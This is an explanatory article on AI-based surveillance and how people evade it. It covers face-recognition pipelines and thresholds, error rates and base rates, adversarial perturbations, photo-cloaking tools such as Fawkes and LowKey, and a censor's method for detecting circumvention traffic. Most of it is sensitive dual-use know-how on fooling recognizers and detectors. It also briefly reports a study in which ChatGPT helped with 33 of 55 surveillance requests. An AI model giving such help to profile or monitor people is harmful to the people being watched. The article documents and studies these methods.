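# AI surveillance and the evasion of it

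## How automated recognition works and how it can be misled

AI surveillance is the use of machine-learning models to identify or follow people from data such as images of their faces and cars, their writing, or their internet traffic. Evasion is anything those people do to make the identification fail, and they increasingly use machine learning for it too. For example, Shpak's *Don't look at me* describes how Benn Jordan, an American enthusiast, took openly available license-plate recognition models and trained a neural network to produce visual noise for a plate, intended to make camera software misread the characters or miss the plate entirely. Street-camera vendors have meanwhile extended their systems to use other cues, such as a car's color or unusual modifications, to help identify it.

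### From a photograph to a match

A recognizer is a model that turns an image of a face or vehicle into numbers and compares them with stored records. Face recognizers follow a fairly fixed sequence. A detector draws a box around each face in the picture. Another model marks landmarks on the face, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points lie as close as possible to their positions in a standard template, and crops out most of what surrounds the face. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes this as the routine of deployed systems. In the paper's own set-up, most of the networks receive an image of 112 by 112 pixels, whatever the size of the original photograph.

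A neural network converts the square into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Its developers have trained it so that two photographs of the same person give lists that lie close together, while photographs of different people give lists that lie further apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the code for this comparison as usually quite simple. The hard part is the network.

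The last step is to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match. This minimum score is called the threshold, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs large public tests of these algorithms, treats the threshold as a policy that the system's owner sets. One common way to choose it is to pick a tolerable error rate and find the score that produces it. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 photographs as if each pair showed two different people, and picked the score that only 1% of pairs exceeded. For four recognizers, this gave thresholds between 0.179 and 0.467. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore a match on one of them and a non-match on another, so a raw score can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced it.

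The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses of facial recognition. Verification is a one-to-one comparison of a face with a single record, as when a phone unlocks. Identification is a one-to-many comparison of a face with every record in a database, as when police try to name a person in a video still. Live facial recognition is also one-to-many, because it compares each passer-by's face with every face on a watchlist.

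False matches add up in a one-to-many search. Grother quotes Apple's estimate that a stranger's face has about a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a phone. At the same error rate, a search through the 12 million mugshots in one of NIST's tests would return about twelve strangers on average. A large search therefore needs either a much stricter threshold or a person to review the results. Grother's slides show both arrangements. In "lights out" systems, no one reviews the software's conclusion. In investigations, the threshold is zero and the software returns its best candidates for a person to review.

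### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a match between two different people, and a miss is a failure to match two images of the same person. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags, and recall is the share of targets that it finds. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. The base rate is the share of targets among everything the system scans.

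The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives real values for some of these. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. It reused photographs from a 2022 test for London's Metropolitan Police, showing 401 people from actors' and extras' agencies and the police cadets. It searched for these people among about 180,000 images, nearly all of them custody photographs. The person had a picture in the database in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914. The recall and false positive rates below are the laboratory's. The other columns apply them to an imaginary batch of 10,000 searches in which 1,000 of the people are in the database (a base rate of 10%), and count at most one match per search.

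| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Found (of 1,000) | Missed | False positives (of 9,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 919 | 81 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 974 | 26 | 18 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 990 | 10 | 243 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 995 | 5 | 1,179 | 46% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 998 | 2 | 2,934 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more people but adds 243 false positives. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds eight more and adds about 2,700 false positives. No threshold eliminates both missed targets and false positives. Precision also depends on the base rate. If the batch contained 100 targets instead of 1,000, precision at a threshold of 0.80 would be about 27%.

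The zero in the top row means there were no false positives in 3,914 searches with mostly good photographs, so the true error rate could still be small but above zero. The false positive rate at a given threshold also differs between racial groups. At 0.80 the laboratory measured false positives in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, so that figure applies only when the person is in the database.

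### Makeup against the detector

Someone who wants to avoid recognition needs a miss, which happens when the score between a new image and their own record falls below the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues call this dodging, and use "impersonation" when the aim is a high score with somebody else's record. Grother calls dodging "evasion", while *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) uses "dodging" only for cases where the system takes the person for someone else. A strict threshold makes it easier to avoid recognition. At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec software missed 8% of people who were not trying to hide.

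The best-known early attempt targeted the detector. In 2010 Adam Harvey, then a master's student at New York University, began designing makeup and hairstyles to defeat Viola-Jones, the standard face detector of the time. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that this detector ran each part of an image through some 20 to 25 stages, which checked for expected patterns of light and dark, such as dark areas around the eyes, a steady nose bridge, and symmetry between left and right. Light paint where the detector expected shadow, or hair across the nose bridge, could lower the score until the software found no face, which prevented the later steps from running. In Harvey's own tests on still photographs, four of the first five looks got past all four versions of the detector that came with a popular software library, and the other got past three. The method worked because Viola-Jones relied on a short,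 fixed list of contrasts. Deep neural networks learn their features from large numbers of varied photographs, so disrupting those few contrasts no longer suffices. By Harvey's account, security systems had dropped Viola-Jones by about 2016, and he has advised against the early looks on the project's page ever since. Harvey also made HyperFace, a textile pattern full of decoy faces for the same detector, but did not sell it because its value as camouflage was temporary.

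### Computing a perturbation

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) credits Szegedy and colleagues with showing that tiny changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, can drastically alter a neural network's output. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and an evader can find one by adapting the method used to train the network. In training, developers compute a gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight in the network moved slightly. An evader keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the image's pixels instead.

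For dodging, let $x$ be the photograph, $f$ the network that produces embeddings and $\delta$ the change to the pixels. The task is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } i.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change faint. A common choice is 16/255, which lets each color value move by at most 16 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The computation starts from slight random noise because at $\delta=0$ the similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. Each round finds the direction that lowers the similarity for each color value, moves the value a small step that way, and trims any total change beyond $\varepsilon$. Ten rounds can be enough. A color image of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values, and although each one shifts the score very little, the shifts add up because they all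 lower it, while the effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out.

All of this requires the network's weights, which police forces and search companies do not hand out. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, list the attacks that remain possible without them. If the system returns its scores, the evader can try many small changes and keep those that help. If it returns only its decisions, the evader can search the same way but with less information. If it returns neither, the evader has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model that is open to inspection, and hope that it also works on the real one. A perturbation that does is said to transfer.

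How far a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the method used to make it. Wang and colleagues tested many methods on 1,000 general images, not faces, with the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The plain iterative method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. It fooled VGG-16, a related network, on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. A newer method, GRA, fooled the surrogate slightly less often (97.5%) but the unseen networks far more often (84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the transformer). The plain method seems to exploit quirks of the one network it has access to.

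It is less clear why perturbations transfer between models. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several theories, including that different models have similar gradients and that they rely on the same fragile image features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that transfer depends on which features a perturbation disrupts. Perturbations made with surrogates hardened against attack tended to disrupt broad, meaningful features. Many models use such features, so these perturbations transferred better.

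A good average success rate is also of limited use to a person posting one photograph. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered image will fool a particular unseen model. The evader also usually controls only one of the two images being compared. *AuraMask* (2026), a design for protective photo filters, assumes that an altered profile picture will be compared with an unaltered photograph that somebody takes of the person in public.

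Even a perturbation computed on the right network can fail if the evader ignores the steps before the network. An evader might compute it on a whole photograph shrunk to the network's input size, but a deployed system crops the photograph first. The face therefore reaches the network larger (1.28 times larger in the main dataset of Parlayıcı and colleagues), and the software samples the picture at different points. On one recognizer, moving those points by half a pixel of the shrunken image cut the success of a standard attack by 55.5 percentage points. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that including alignment and cropping in the computation restored most of the lost success, even when the system used a different face detector from the evader's.

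### License plates, writing and internet traffic

Other kinds of surveillance follow the same steps of extracting features, comparing them and making a decision. A license-plate reader finds the plate, converts it to text and looks the text up in a watchlist. Many readers also record the car's make and color. The lookup is stricter than a comparison of faces. One misread character can cause the reader to miss a listed car or flag the wrong driver.

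Authorship matching software compares the features of one text with those of others. These features may be counts of common words and punctuation marks, or an embedding from a language model. A close match can link an anonymous account to a name or to another account of the same person, which is called deanonymization. Rewriting a text is the counterpart of perturbing an image, but it is less precise because a writer can't change a word's meaning as slightly as one can change a pixel's brightness.

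Internet censors use deep packet inspection, the examination of traffic in transit, to identify types of connection. Encryption hides the content, but the size, order and timing of the packets remain visible. A classifier compares these with the patterns of circumvention tools, such as VPNs and proxies, which carry blocked traffic past a censor. The threshold for a match involves the same trade-off as in identifying people. A loose one catches more of the tools but also blocks more ordinary connections. Users of the tools respond with traffic shaping, which changes the packets so that the connection resembles something harmless. They often find out within seconds whether this worked, an advantage over people walking past a camera, who may never learn whether the software found a match.

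### Noticing evasion, and noticing surveillance

A disguise that prevents a match can still attract notice, either by failing an automated check or by looking odd to a guard. Grother's diagram of a verification system includes a separate component for detecting attacks, and Petrelli and colleagues describe "liveness" checks on skin texture, blinking and depth, which developers built mainly to catch people who hold up a photograph or wear a mask of somebody else. Laboratory scores tend to leave out the risk of being noticed. Parlayıcı and colleagues, for example, count an evasion as successful when the detector finds no face. That is reasonable for a picture on a website, but at a staffed gate a person whose face the system can't detect would probably attract attention.

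People under surveillance can also try to detect it by finding out where the cameras are, whether a phone carries spyware or which connections a network blocks. None of this requires a recognizer to fail. Shpak reports that Jordan, who made the license-plate noise, did this with the security specialist John Gaines. They used Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, to find cameras from Flock Safety, which sells surveillance systems to American police. Anyone could open the live streams and 30 days of recordings without a password. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that at least 60 cameras were exposed this way. The company blamed a misconfiguration and said it had fixed the problem.

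## Theory: who gains by moving last, and why rare targets are hard to find

Most arguments about whether surveillance or evasion can be expected to win are based on who moves last, how rare the targets are, or how much surveillance costs. Each argument relies on assumptions that hold for some kinds of surveillance but not others.

### Altered photographs and later models

Suppose people alter every picture of themselves before posting it, so that a company collecting pictures from the web will fail to recognize later, unaltered photographs of them. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this can't protect them for long. Users can't change the alteration once the company has copied a picture, but the company can choose its recognizer afterwards and choose again every year. The alteration therefore has to fool every model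 that anyone builds while the face stays recognizable, which can be ten years or more.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game in rounds. In each round the user posts new altered pictures, and the company adds them to its collection. If the company ever finds a method that defeats the earlier alterations, it can use the old pictures and ignore the newer ones. A better alteration then doesn't help the user, because the old pictures still show the same face. The researchers therefore say there is no true arms race.

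The researchers tested the argument on Fawkes and LowKey, two free tools that add adversarial perturbations to photographs. Their main dataset had over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They altered all of one celebrity's pictures in the collection, tested whether a recognizer could identify that person in unaltered pictures, and averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The tools worked against an older recognizer called WebFace, which misidentified protected people 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

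Newer recognizers were much better at identifying people despite the perturbations. The first release of Fawkes, in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the model it had targeted. An update in April 2021 raised the error rate on its own target to 100% and also worked on several other models. But it failed against MagFace, a recognizer published a month before the update, and against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey fooled MagFace, but the adapted CLIP made errors on only 16% of the pictures. Switching to the newer version of Fawkes later gave little protection. When half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error rate on the new version's own target was 6%.

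Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present these results as showing that a company can simply wait, but the dates only partly support that. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so LowKey's failure against it shows that the tool didn't transfer to an unfamiliar design, whatever the effect of time. Their side experiment on general images is better evidence about time. They computed perturbations on four models available in 2015 and tested them on later models. Accuracy on the altered images rose unevenly, from 8% for a model from December 2015 (76% without the alteration) to 57% for one from October 2020 (83% without).

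A company that doesn't want to wait can run labeled photographs of other people through the protection tools and train its recognizer to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with 265 of the celebrities, and afterwards the error rate for protected people was no higher than the average person's. The training photographs come from a public collection that already has labels. *Protego* (2025), a paper on a newer protection tool, calls retraining on protected photographs impractical for large search engines because somebody would have to label the photographs by hand, but this method doesn't require that. A tool that gave each user a secret random variation might resist this kind of training, but designing one was an open problem in 2021, and a company could still defeat it by waiting.

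The researchers also trained a detector on altered and unaltered pictures of 25 people. On pictures of 20 other people, it had a precision and recall of 99.8% for both tools. A company could use such a detector to keep only the unaltered pictures. One unaltered picture online was already enough to break the protection, and most people posted some before these tools existed.

These experiments used curated pictures and protected only one person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But the faces were already cropped and aligned, so the perturbations didn't have to survive an unknown cropping step. According to *Unlearnable Faces* (2026), earlier work found that just converting pictures to grayscale, compressing them or resizing them removes much of the protection.

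### When the evader can move last

The argument about photographs works because the company can keep them and analyze them again later. Posted text can also be kept and analyzed later, since a writer can delete a post but not other people's copies of it. A rewrite meant to hide the author therefore has to defeat future authorship matching as well as today's.

A disguise or a proxy server is different because its user can replace it tomorrow. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues themselves say that evasion at the moment of recognition favors the evader. The operator has to commit to a recognizer, and the evader can then adapt to it. That advantage is smaller if the evader never learns whether the disguise worked, and it applies only to decisions made on the spot. Changing makeup later doesn't alter footage that a camera has already stored, so if the police can wait until next year to identify someone,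 the footage is as vulnerable as a posted photograph. A censor usually has less time because it has to recognize a connection while the connection is still useful, although a recording might help it identify the user later.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models an organization that deploys a classifier and people who change their behavior to get a better result from it. Earlier work assumed that the organization moves first and that people respond at once. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and find that the side that updates faster moves last. For example, spammers can tune their messages to a spam filter that stays in place for months. But if the filter's owner retrains it every few hours, spammers who adapt once a week have to choose messages that will still get through after the filter has reacted.

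A person who changes disguises every week moves last against a police force that replaces its software every few years, but wouldn't against a vendor that retrained overnight on the latest failures. Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides can prefer the same order of play. That finding doesn't carry over to a contest in which anything the watcher or the evader gains, the other loses.

An evader that moves quickly may still have some feature that changes slowly. Snowflake, a circumvention tool, relays traffic through a large pool of volunteers, many of whom run it in their web browsers. For *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026), Chen, Bocovich and colleagues posed as ordinary users for 48 days in 2025 and collected more than 21,000 proxy addresses. Proxies came and went so quickly that blocking individual addresses had a limited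 effect. But the volunteers were concentrated in certain networks, mostly those of home internet providers. Blocking the top 1% of observed networks would have cut off more than 30% of observed proxies, while affecting about 2.5% of the million most popular websites.

Sometimes neither side knows what the other has chosen. In that case the evader can gain by choosing at random, as Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, show with a game between a user who perturbs photographs and a recognizer's owner who processes them to weaken the perturbation. Both sides know which recognizer is in use and which methods are available. The researchers measured how often the recognizer named the person for 36 combinations of perturbation and processing. The best strategies use only these four:

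| User's perturbation | Owner adds noise | Owner blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared for blurring | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Prepared for several kinds of processing | 5.2% | 9.5% |

A user who always picks the top row limits recognition to 8.6%, compared with 87.8% for unaltered pictures. Picking the top row 61% of the time and the bottom row 39% of the time limits the average to about 7.3%, whichever listed countermeasure the owner uses. The gain is small, and the limit doesn't hold for countermeasures missing from the list. A user who didn't know that the owner could add noise would pick the top row, expect at most 5.8%, and get 8.6%. A future recognizer isn't on any such list, so randomizing doesn't answer the objection from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

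### Why rare targets produce so many false positives

The arithmetic of base rates favors the evader even when the watcher's classifier is good. Let $T$ mean that a connection is a target and $F$ that the classifier flags it. Bayes' rule then gives the precision as

$$P(T\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(F\mid T)\,P(T)+P(F\mid \text{not }T)\,P(\text{not }T)}.$$

Here $P(F\mid T)$ is the recall $r$, $P(F\mid\text{not }T)$ is the false positive rate $f$, and $P(T)$ is the base rate $b$. Dividing the top and bottom by $b$ gives

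$$\text{precision}=\frac{r}{r+f\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-b}{b},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of ordinary connections for each target. For most flags to be correct, $f\lambda$ must be smaller than $r$. Since recall can't exceed 1, a search for one connection in a million needs a false positive rate below about one in a million.

Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, show how rare targets reduce the precision of a censor's classifier. They recorded statistics on about 54 million ordinary connections over two weeks on a university's wireless network, and generated their own traffic with obfs4, a tool that makes connections to the anonymity network Tor look like random data. They then rebuilt a published type of classifier that uses packet sizes and how random the data seem. It had a recall of 98% and a false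 positive rate of 3%. When half of all connections are targets, its precision is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.03), or 97%. With 1,000 ordinary connections for each target, its precision falls to 0.98/(0.98 + 30), or about 3%, although its recall and false positive rate are unchanged. Given a million ordinary connections and a thousand targets, it flags 30,000 ordinary connections and 980 targets.

Reducing false positives would help much more than improving recall. Wails and colleagues tuned the classifier by hand to the peculiarities of obfs4, and its precision held up at base rates roughly a thousand times lower, but recall fell to 47%. When they changed obfs4 slightly, the tuned classifier found none of the new connections. Its precision had come from a narrow description of the target, which also made it easy to evade. A neural network did better without hand-tuning, finding nearly all the obfs4 connections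 with a false positive rate of 0.29%. That gives a precision of 26% at one target per thousand ordinary connections, but at one per million it would again be close to zero.

The remedy that Wails and colleagues propose for the censor is to judge servers instead of single connections. Many people use the same proxy server, so the censor can count how many of the connections to each server the neural network flags. For a proxy the share should be near the recall, and for an ordinary server near the false positive rate. The censor puts its threshold halfway between the two and waits for enough connections. If errors are independent, the number it needs is

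$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(4/\alpha^2)}{(r-f)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of error that the censor will accept for each server. With a recall of 96%, a false positive rate of 0.051% (their estimates from validation data) and $\alpha$ of one in a million, it needs 32 connections.

This restored nearly all the precision in their test. Among 410,911 servers, the average number of false positives fell to about one or fewer once the censor had seen some 30 connections to each server it judged. For the modified tool, it reached zero after 38 connections. The method also identified all 15 of the researchers' proxy servers, though that is a small sample from which to infer perfect recall. It does not classify servers with too few connections, and it assumes that proxies keep the same address. An operator who retired each address after 20 connections would prevent the censor from seeing enough of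 them. Wails and colleagues therefore recommend short-lived proxies like Snowflake's.

Repeated observation would probably help less with faces, because the errors aren't independent. A stranger who resembles someone on a watchlist will resemble them at the next camera too.

A watcher can also get high precision by accepting that it will miss most targets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) examines attacks that infer the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from its traffic pattern. For 17 chatbot models, with 10,000 ordinary conversations per sensitive one, the projected precision was 100% if the watcher settled for catching only 5–20% of the sensitive conversations. Even if the true false positive rate is slightly above zero, a low base rate doesn't reliably protect any one person, because the targets who are flagged can't count on being hidden among false positives.

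The damage from low precision depends on what the watcher does with a flag. The detector of altered photographs described above achieved its 99.8% precision on a test set in which half the pictures were altered. If one picture in a thousand were altered, precision would be about 33%. A company that only wants to discard altered pictures loses little by discarding some ordinary ones too. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also suggest that police might target people whose pictures show signs of alteration, and at 33% precision two of every three flagged pictures would be false leads. Even the censor's 3% precision is about thirty times the share of targets in all traffic. That is too low for automatic blocking, but the flags could be a good starting point if checking each one takes little effort.

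### What cheaper surveillance changes

For most of history, the difficulty of checking information protected people. Lawyers use the term practical obscurity for information that is public in principle but takes too much time, effort or money to assemble. The US Supreme Court relied on the idea in 1989, after a CBS News correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal record. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* explains that the correspondent could have looked for arrests at local courthouses, but the Court refused access to the compiled record. The Court described such records as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information", in a passage quoted in the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update*.

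Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on this kind of protection. Police in one case had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days, and Bankston and Soltani estimated what it would cost federal agents to follow someone for that long by other means. An agent costs about $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars, so that one of them is in position whichever way the suspect turns. A radio beeper, which gives the direction of the car from a few miles away, reduces this to two agents in one car. A GPS device requires agents only to install and remove it, and a phone company can supply locations without any agents in the field.

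| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| Phone company, most expensive (T-Mobile) | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company, cheapest (Sprint) | $30 | $0.04 |

Bankston and Soltani propose that a new technique should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes tracking at least ten times cheaper, though they admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The beeper falls short of this threshold because it costs well over a third as much as the five cars, but GPS easily meets it, at about a three-hundredth of the cost of the beeper.

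GPS tracking increases the number of people an agency can follow, even though a device gives no more information about where a car went than five competent agents could. When the Supreme Court ruled in the GPS case in 2012, the FBI had about 3,000 devices in use. Following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents on duty at every hour, more than the 13,785 in the whole bureau. With the 50-hour weeks that Bankston and Soltani assume, filling those shifts would take about 50,000 agents.

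Cheaper tracking also lowers the suspicion an agency needs before tracking someone is worthwhile. Suppose that finding a real target is worth $1 million to the agency (an invented figure). At $184,800 a person, following someone pays only if the chance that they are a target exceeds about 18%. At $240, a chance of one in 4,200 is enough, and at $30, one in 33,000. The agency can then profitably search groups in which almost everyone is innocent. Because these groups contain so few targets, a classifier with unchanged error rates will flag more innocent people in total, and they will make up a larger share of everyone it flags.

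Bankston and Soltani's figures leave out the costs of equipment and of reviewing the data. Equipment may not be much of an obstacle for a government. Wails and colleagues estimate that running their neural network on every connection in a busy internet backbone link would take at most 50 graphics processors, costing up to $250,000 in total. Review is a bigger omission, because making sense of 28 days of coordinates for a whole city would take an enormous staff. AI could do much of the work of reviewing the data and setting up the surveillance. In the tests reported in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, such as designing systems, profiling individuals and writing monitoring code. The study didn't measure how much money or time this would save an agency.

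The cost of storing a byte has also fallen steeply over recent decades, according to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), a paper about recording encrypted traffic now in order to read it later. Police can use five cars to follow only someone they already suspect. But an agency that stores everyone's movements can choose a suspect and then look up where that person went last year, when they had no particular reason to hide.

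## Laboratory tests of photographs altered to defeat face recognition

A photograph can't be adapted to new recognizers after it is posted, so its owner can at most hope to defeat the ones in use now. Papers on protection tools often report that the tools defeat current recognizers more than 90% of the time, even recognizers the tools had no access to. The tests differ in what they count as success, and most of the recent ones give the recognizer a picture that a deployed system would never receive.

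### Fawkes and LowKey

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) assumed that a company would train its model on each person's photographs. The tool takes a picture of the user and a picture of somebody who looks very different, then looks for a faint change to the user's picture that moves its embedding toward the other picture's. A model trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong features for the user and fails to recognize them in an unaltered photograph. Shan and colleagues reported over 95% protection however the company trained its model, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of the user's pictures in the training set were unaltered, protection stayed above 80% with an extra decoy identity.

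In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected that the owners of large recognizers don't retrain them on each person's photographs. Fawkes's tests on commercial services had also used only 50 stored pictures. LowKey instead alters each photograph to move its embedding as far as possible from the original's in four networks at once, with a penalty for visible changes. Every round of the computation includes detecting, aligning and cropping the face, the steps that come before the network. It also uses a blurred copy of the picture to make the perturbation less dependent on the finest detail.

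In a test of commercial services in early 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues altered stored pictures of 100 celebrities with Fawkes or LowKey, put them in a collection with a million pictures of other people, and searched it with unaltered photographs of the celebrities. Amazon's service ranked the right person first in 93.7% of searches when the stored pictures were unaltered, 77.5% with Fawkes and 0.6% with LowKey. The right person was among the 50 closest matches in 94.9% of searches with Fawkes and 2.4% with LowKey. Microsoft's service, which searched a smaller collection, recognized 0.1% of photographs of people whose stored pictures LowKey had altered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues soon found a recognizer that LowKey rarely defeated.

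### Makeup and generated faces

Both tools leave visible noise on the face, so later researchers tried to hide the perturbation in natural-looking changes. AMT-GAN (2022) transfers makeup from a reference photograph onto the user's face, and its developers trained it so that a recognizer would match the result to a chosen other person. CLIP2Protect (2023) starts from a written description of the makeup and searches among the faces an image generator can produce. DiffAM (2024) uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Its paper reports an average success rate of 75.8% across four recognizers.

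These rates are for impersonation, which this research usually emphasizes but which is a questionable measure of privacy. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that successful impersonation doesn't guarantee successful dodging. An altered photograph can match the chosen stranger and still match its owner.

Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023), in *DiffProtect*, whose final version appeared in a journal in 2026, change the face itself. Their system splits a photograph into a code $z$ for its main features and a second code for the remaining detail. It keeps the detail and searches for a slightly different main code $z'$:

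$$\min_{z'}\ \sum_{g}\Big[1-\cos\big(g(D(z')),\,g(t)\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad |z'_i-z_i|<0.03.$$

Here $D$ is the diffusion model that turns the codes back into a picture, $t$ is a photograph of the person to impersonate, and each $g$ is a surrogate recognizer. The altered photograph might show a slightly different expression, with no added noise pattern.

DiffProtect altered 1,000 celebrity portraits so that face recognizers would mistake each one for a target person. It succeeded 60.3–78.4% of the time against three recognizers that it hadn't used to work out the alterations. AMT-GAN succeeded 41.9–60.0% of the time on the same portraits, and unaltered photographs passed for the target 1.1–7.3% of the time. On a second set of portraits, DiffProtect succeeded 52.9–57.7% of the time. Its stronger settings can change the user's looks, and in one example the face took on the target's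 heart shape. Adding a constraint that preserves the layout of the face reduced success on the celebrity portraits to 48.7–69.3%.

Biometric Update's *A new kind of digital camouflage emerges from DARPA AI research* reports that about 80% of participants in a user study chose DiffProtect's pictures as the ones they would most likely share, and that commercial services misidentified the pictures "with high confidence". The 2023 version gives a more modest result for Face++. When it compared the celebrity portraits with the target, the confidence score averaged 62.8%. That was higher than for the other methods, but we can't tell from an average how many pictures counted as matches. DiffProtect also needs powerful hardware, and even a version that takes half the time is too slow for most consumers.

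People now edit many portraits with image generators, and software can often still recognize the edited face. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore combine editing with protection from face recognition in *Flux-Guard*. A text prompt sets the edit, and in the later stages of generation the system also moves the face's embedding toward another person's. They report that this also works against commercial services.

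### Masks that follow the face, and filters people would use

Most of these methods compute new alterations for every photograph, which can take minutes. Protego learns a single mask for each user and bends it to fit the pose and expression in each new picture or video frame. It stores the mask on a flattened map of the face's surface, where features such as the tip of the nose always have the same position.

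Protego also addresses a weakness in earlier tools. Their altered pictures of one person differ from the originals but resemble each other, so a search with one altered picture finds the others. Protego therefore trains its mask to make altered pictures dissimilar to unaltered ones and to spread the altered pictures' embeddings in as many directions as possible, measured by the volume the embeddings span.

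*Protego* reports tests on 20 celebrities in a database of about 41,000 pictures. For a person with 50 pictures in the database, the search returned the 50 closest matches, and recall was the share of those that showed that person. Recall fell from 71.7% to at most 1.1% when only the search picture or only the stored pictures carried the mask, but only to 18.1% when both did. The researchers had computed the mask using nine other recognizers, but five of those were trained on the same collection of faces as the tested one, so the tested recognizer was not very unfamiliar.

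According to *AuraMask*, people downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, but few regularly use such protection, partly because its visible traces spoil pictures meant to make a good impression. AuraMask therefore makes the change obvious but attractive. Its developers trained networks to imitate popular Instagram filters while lowering the similarity to the original face. A trained network alters a picture in one to three seconds.

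The developers made 40 filters against one recognizer, ArcFace, and 40 against both ArcFace and VGGFace2. They then tested how often a recognizer still matched a filtered picture with the original. When the black-and-white filter Moon was trained on both recognizers, ArcFace matched the pictures 1.1% of the time, VGGFace2 7.7% and Facenet, which was not used to train either version, 9.6%. When Moon was trained on ArcFace alone, the rates were 0.8% for ArcFace, 99.6% for VGGFace2 and 87.4% for Facenet.

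In two rounds of a survey with 630 participants in total, people rated Moon as more acceptable than Fawkes and LowKey. The other filters did better than these older tools in only some comparisons. However, participants saw only the filters trained on ArcFace alone, which barely protect people from other recognizers. The survey didn't test whether people find the stronger filters acceptable.

In the same comparison with originals, ArcFace matched 97.4% of LowKey's pictures. This is compatible with LowKey's results on Amazon's service because the tests were very different. In a search through a million faces, a stranger's picture can score higher than a weakened match, while in AuraMask's test the match only has to stay above a threshold.

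### The picture that reaches the recognizer

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined the original evaluations of thirteen protection methods from 2021 to 2026. They read the evaluation code where possible and relied on the attack code or the paper for the three methods without it. Seven evaluations, including those of DiffAM and DiffProtect, shrank the whole photograph to the recognizer's input size. Four, including those of AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect and Protego, cut out the detector's box around the face but didn't align the face. One didn't document its procedure. Only the evaluation of TIP-IM, a noise-based method from 2021, aligned the face to a template as deployed systems do.

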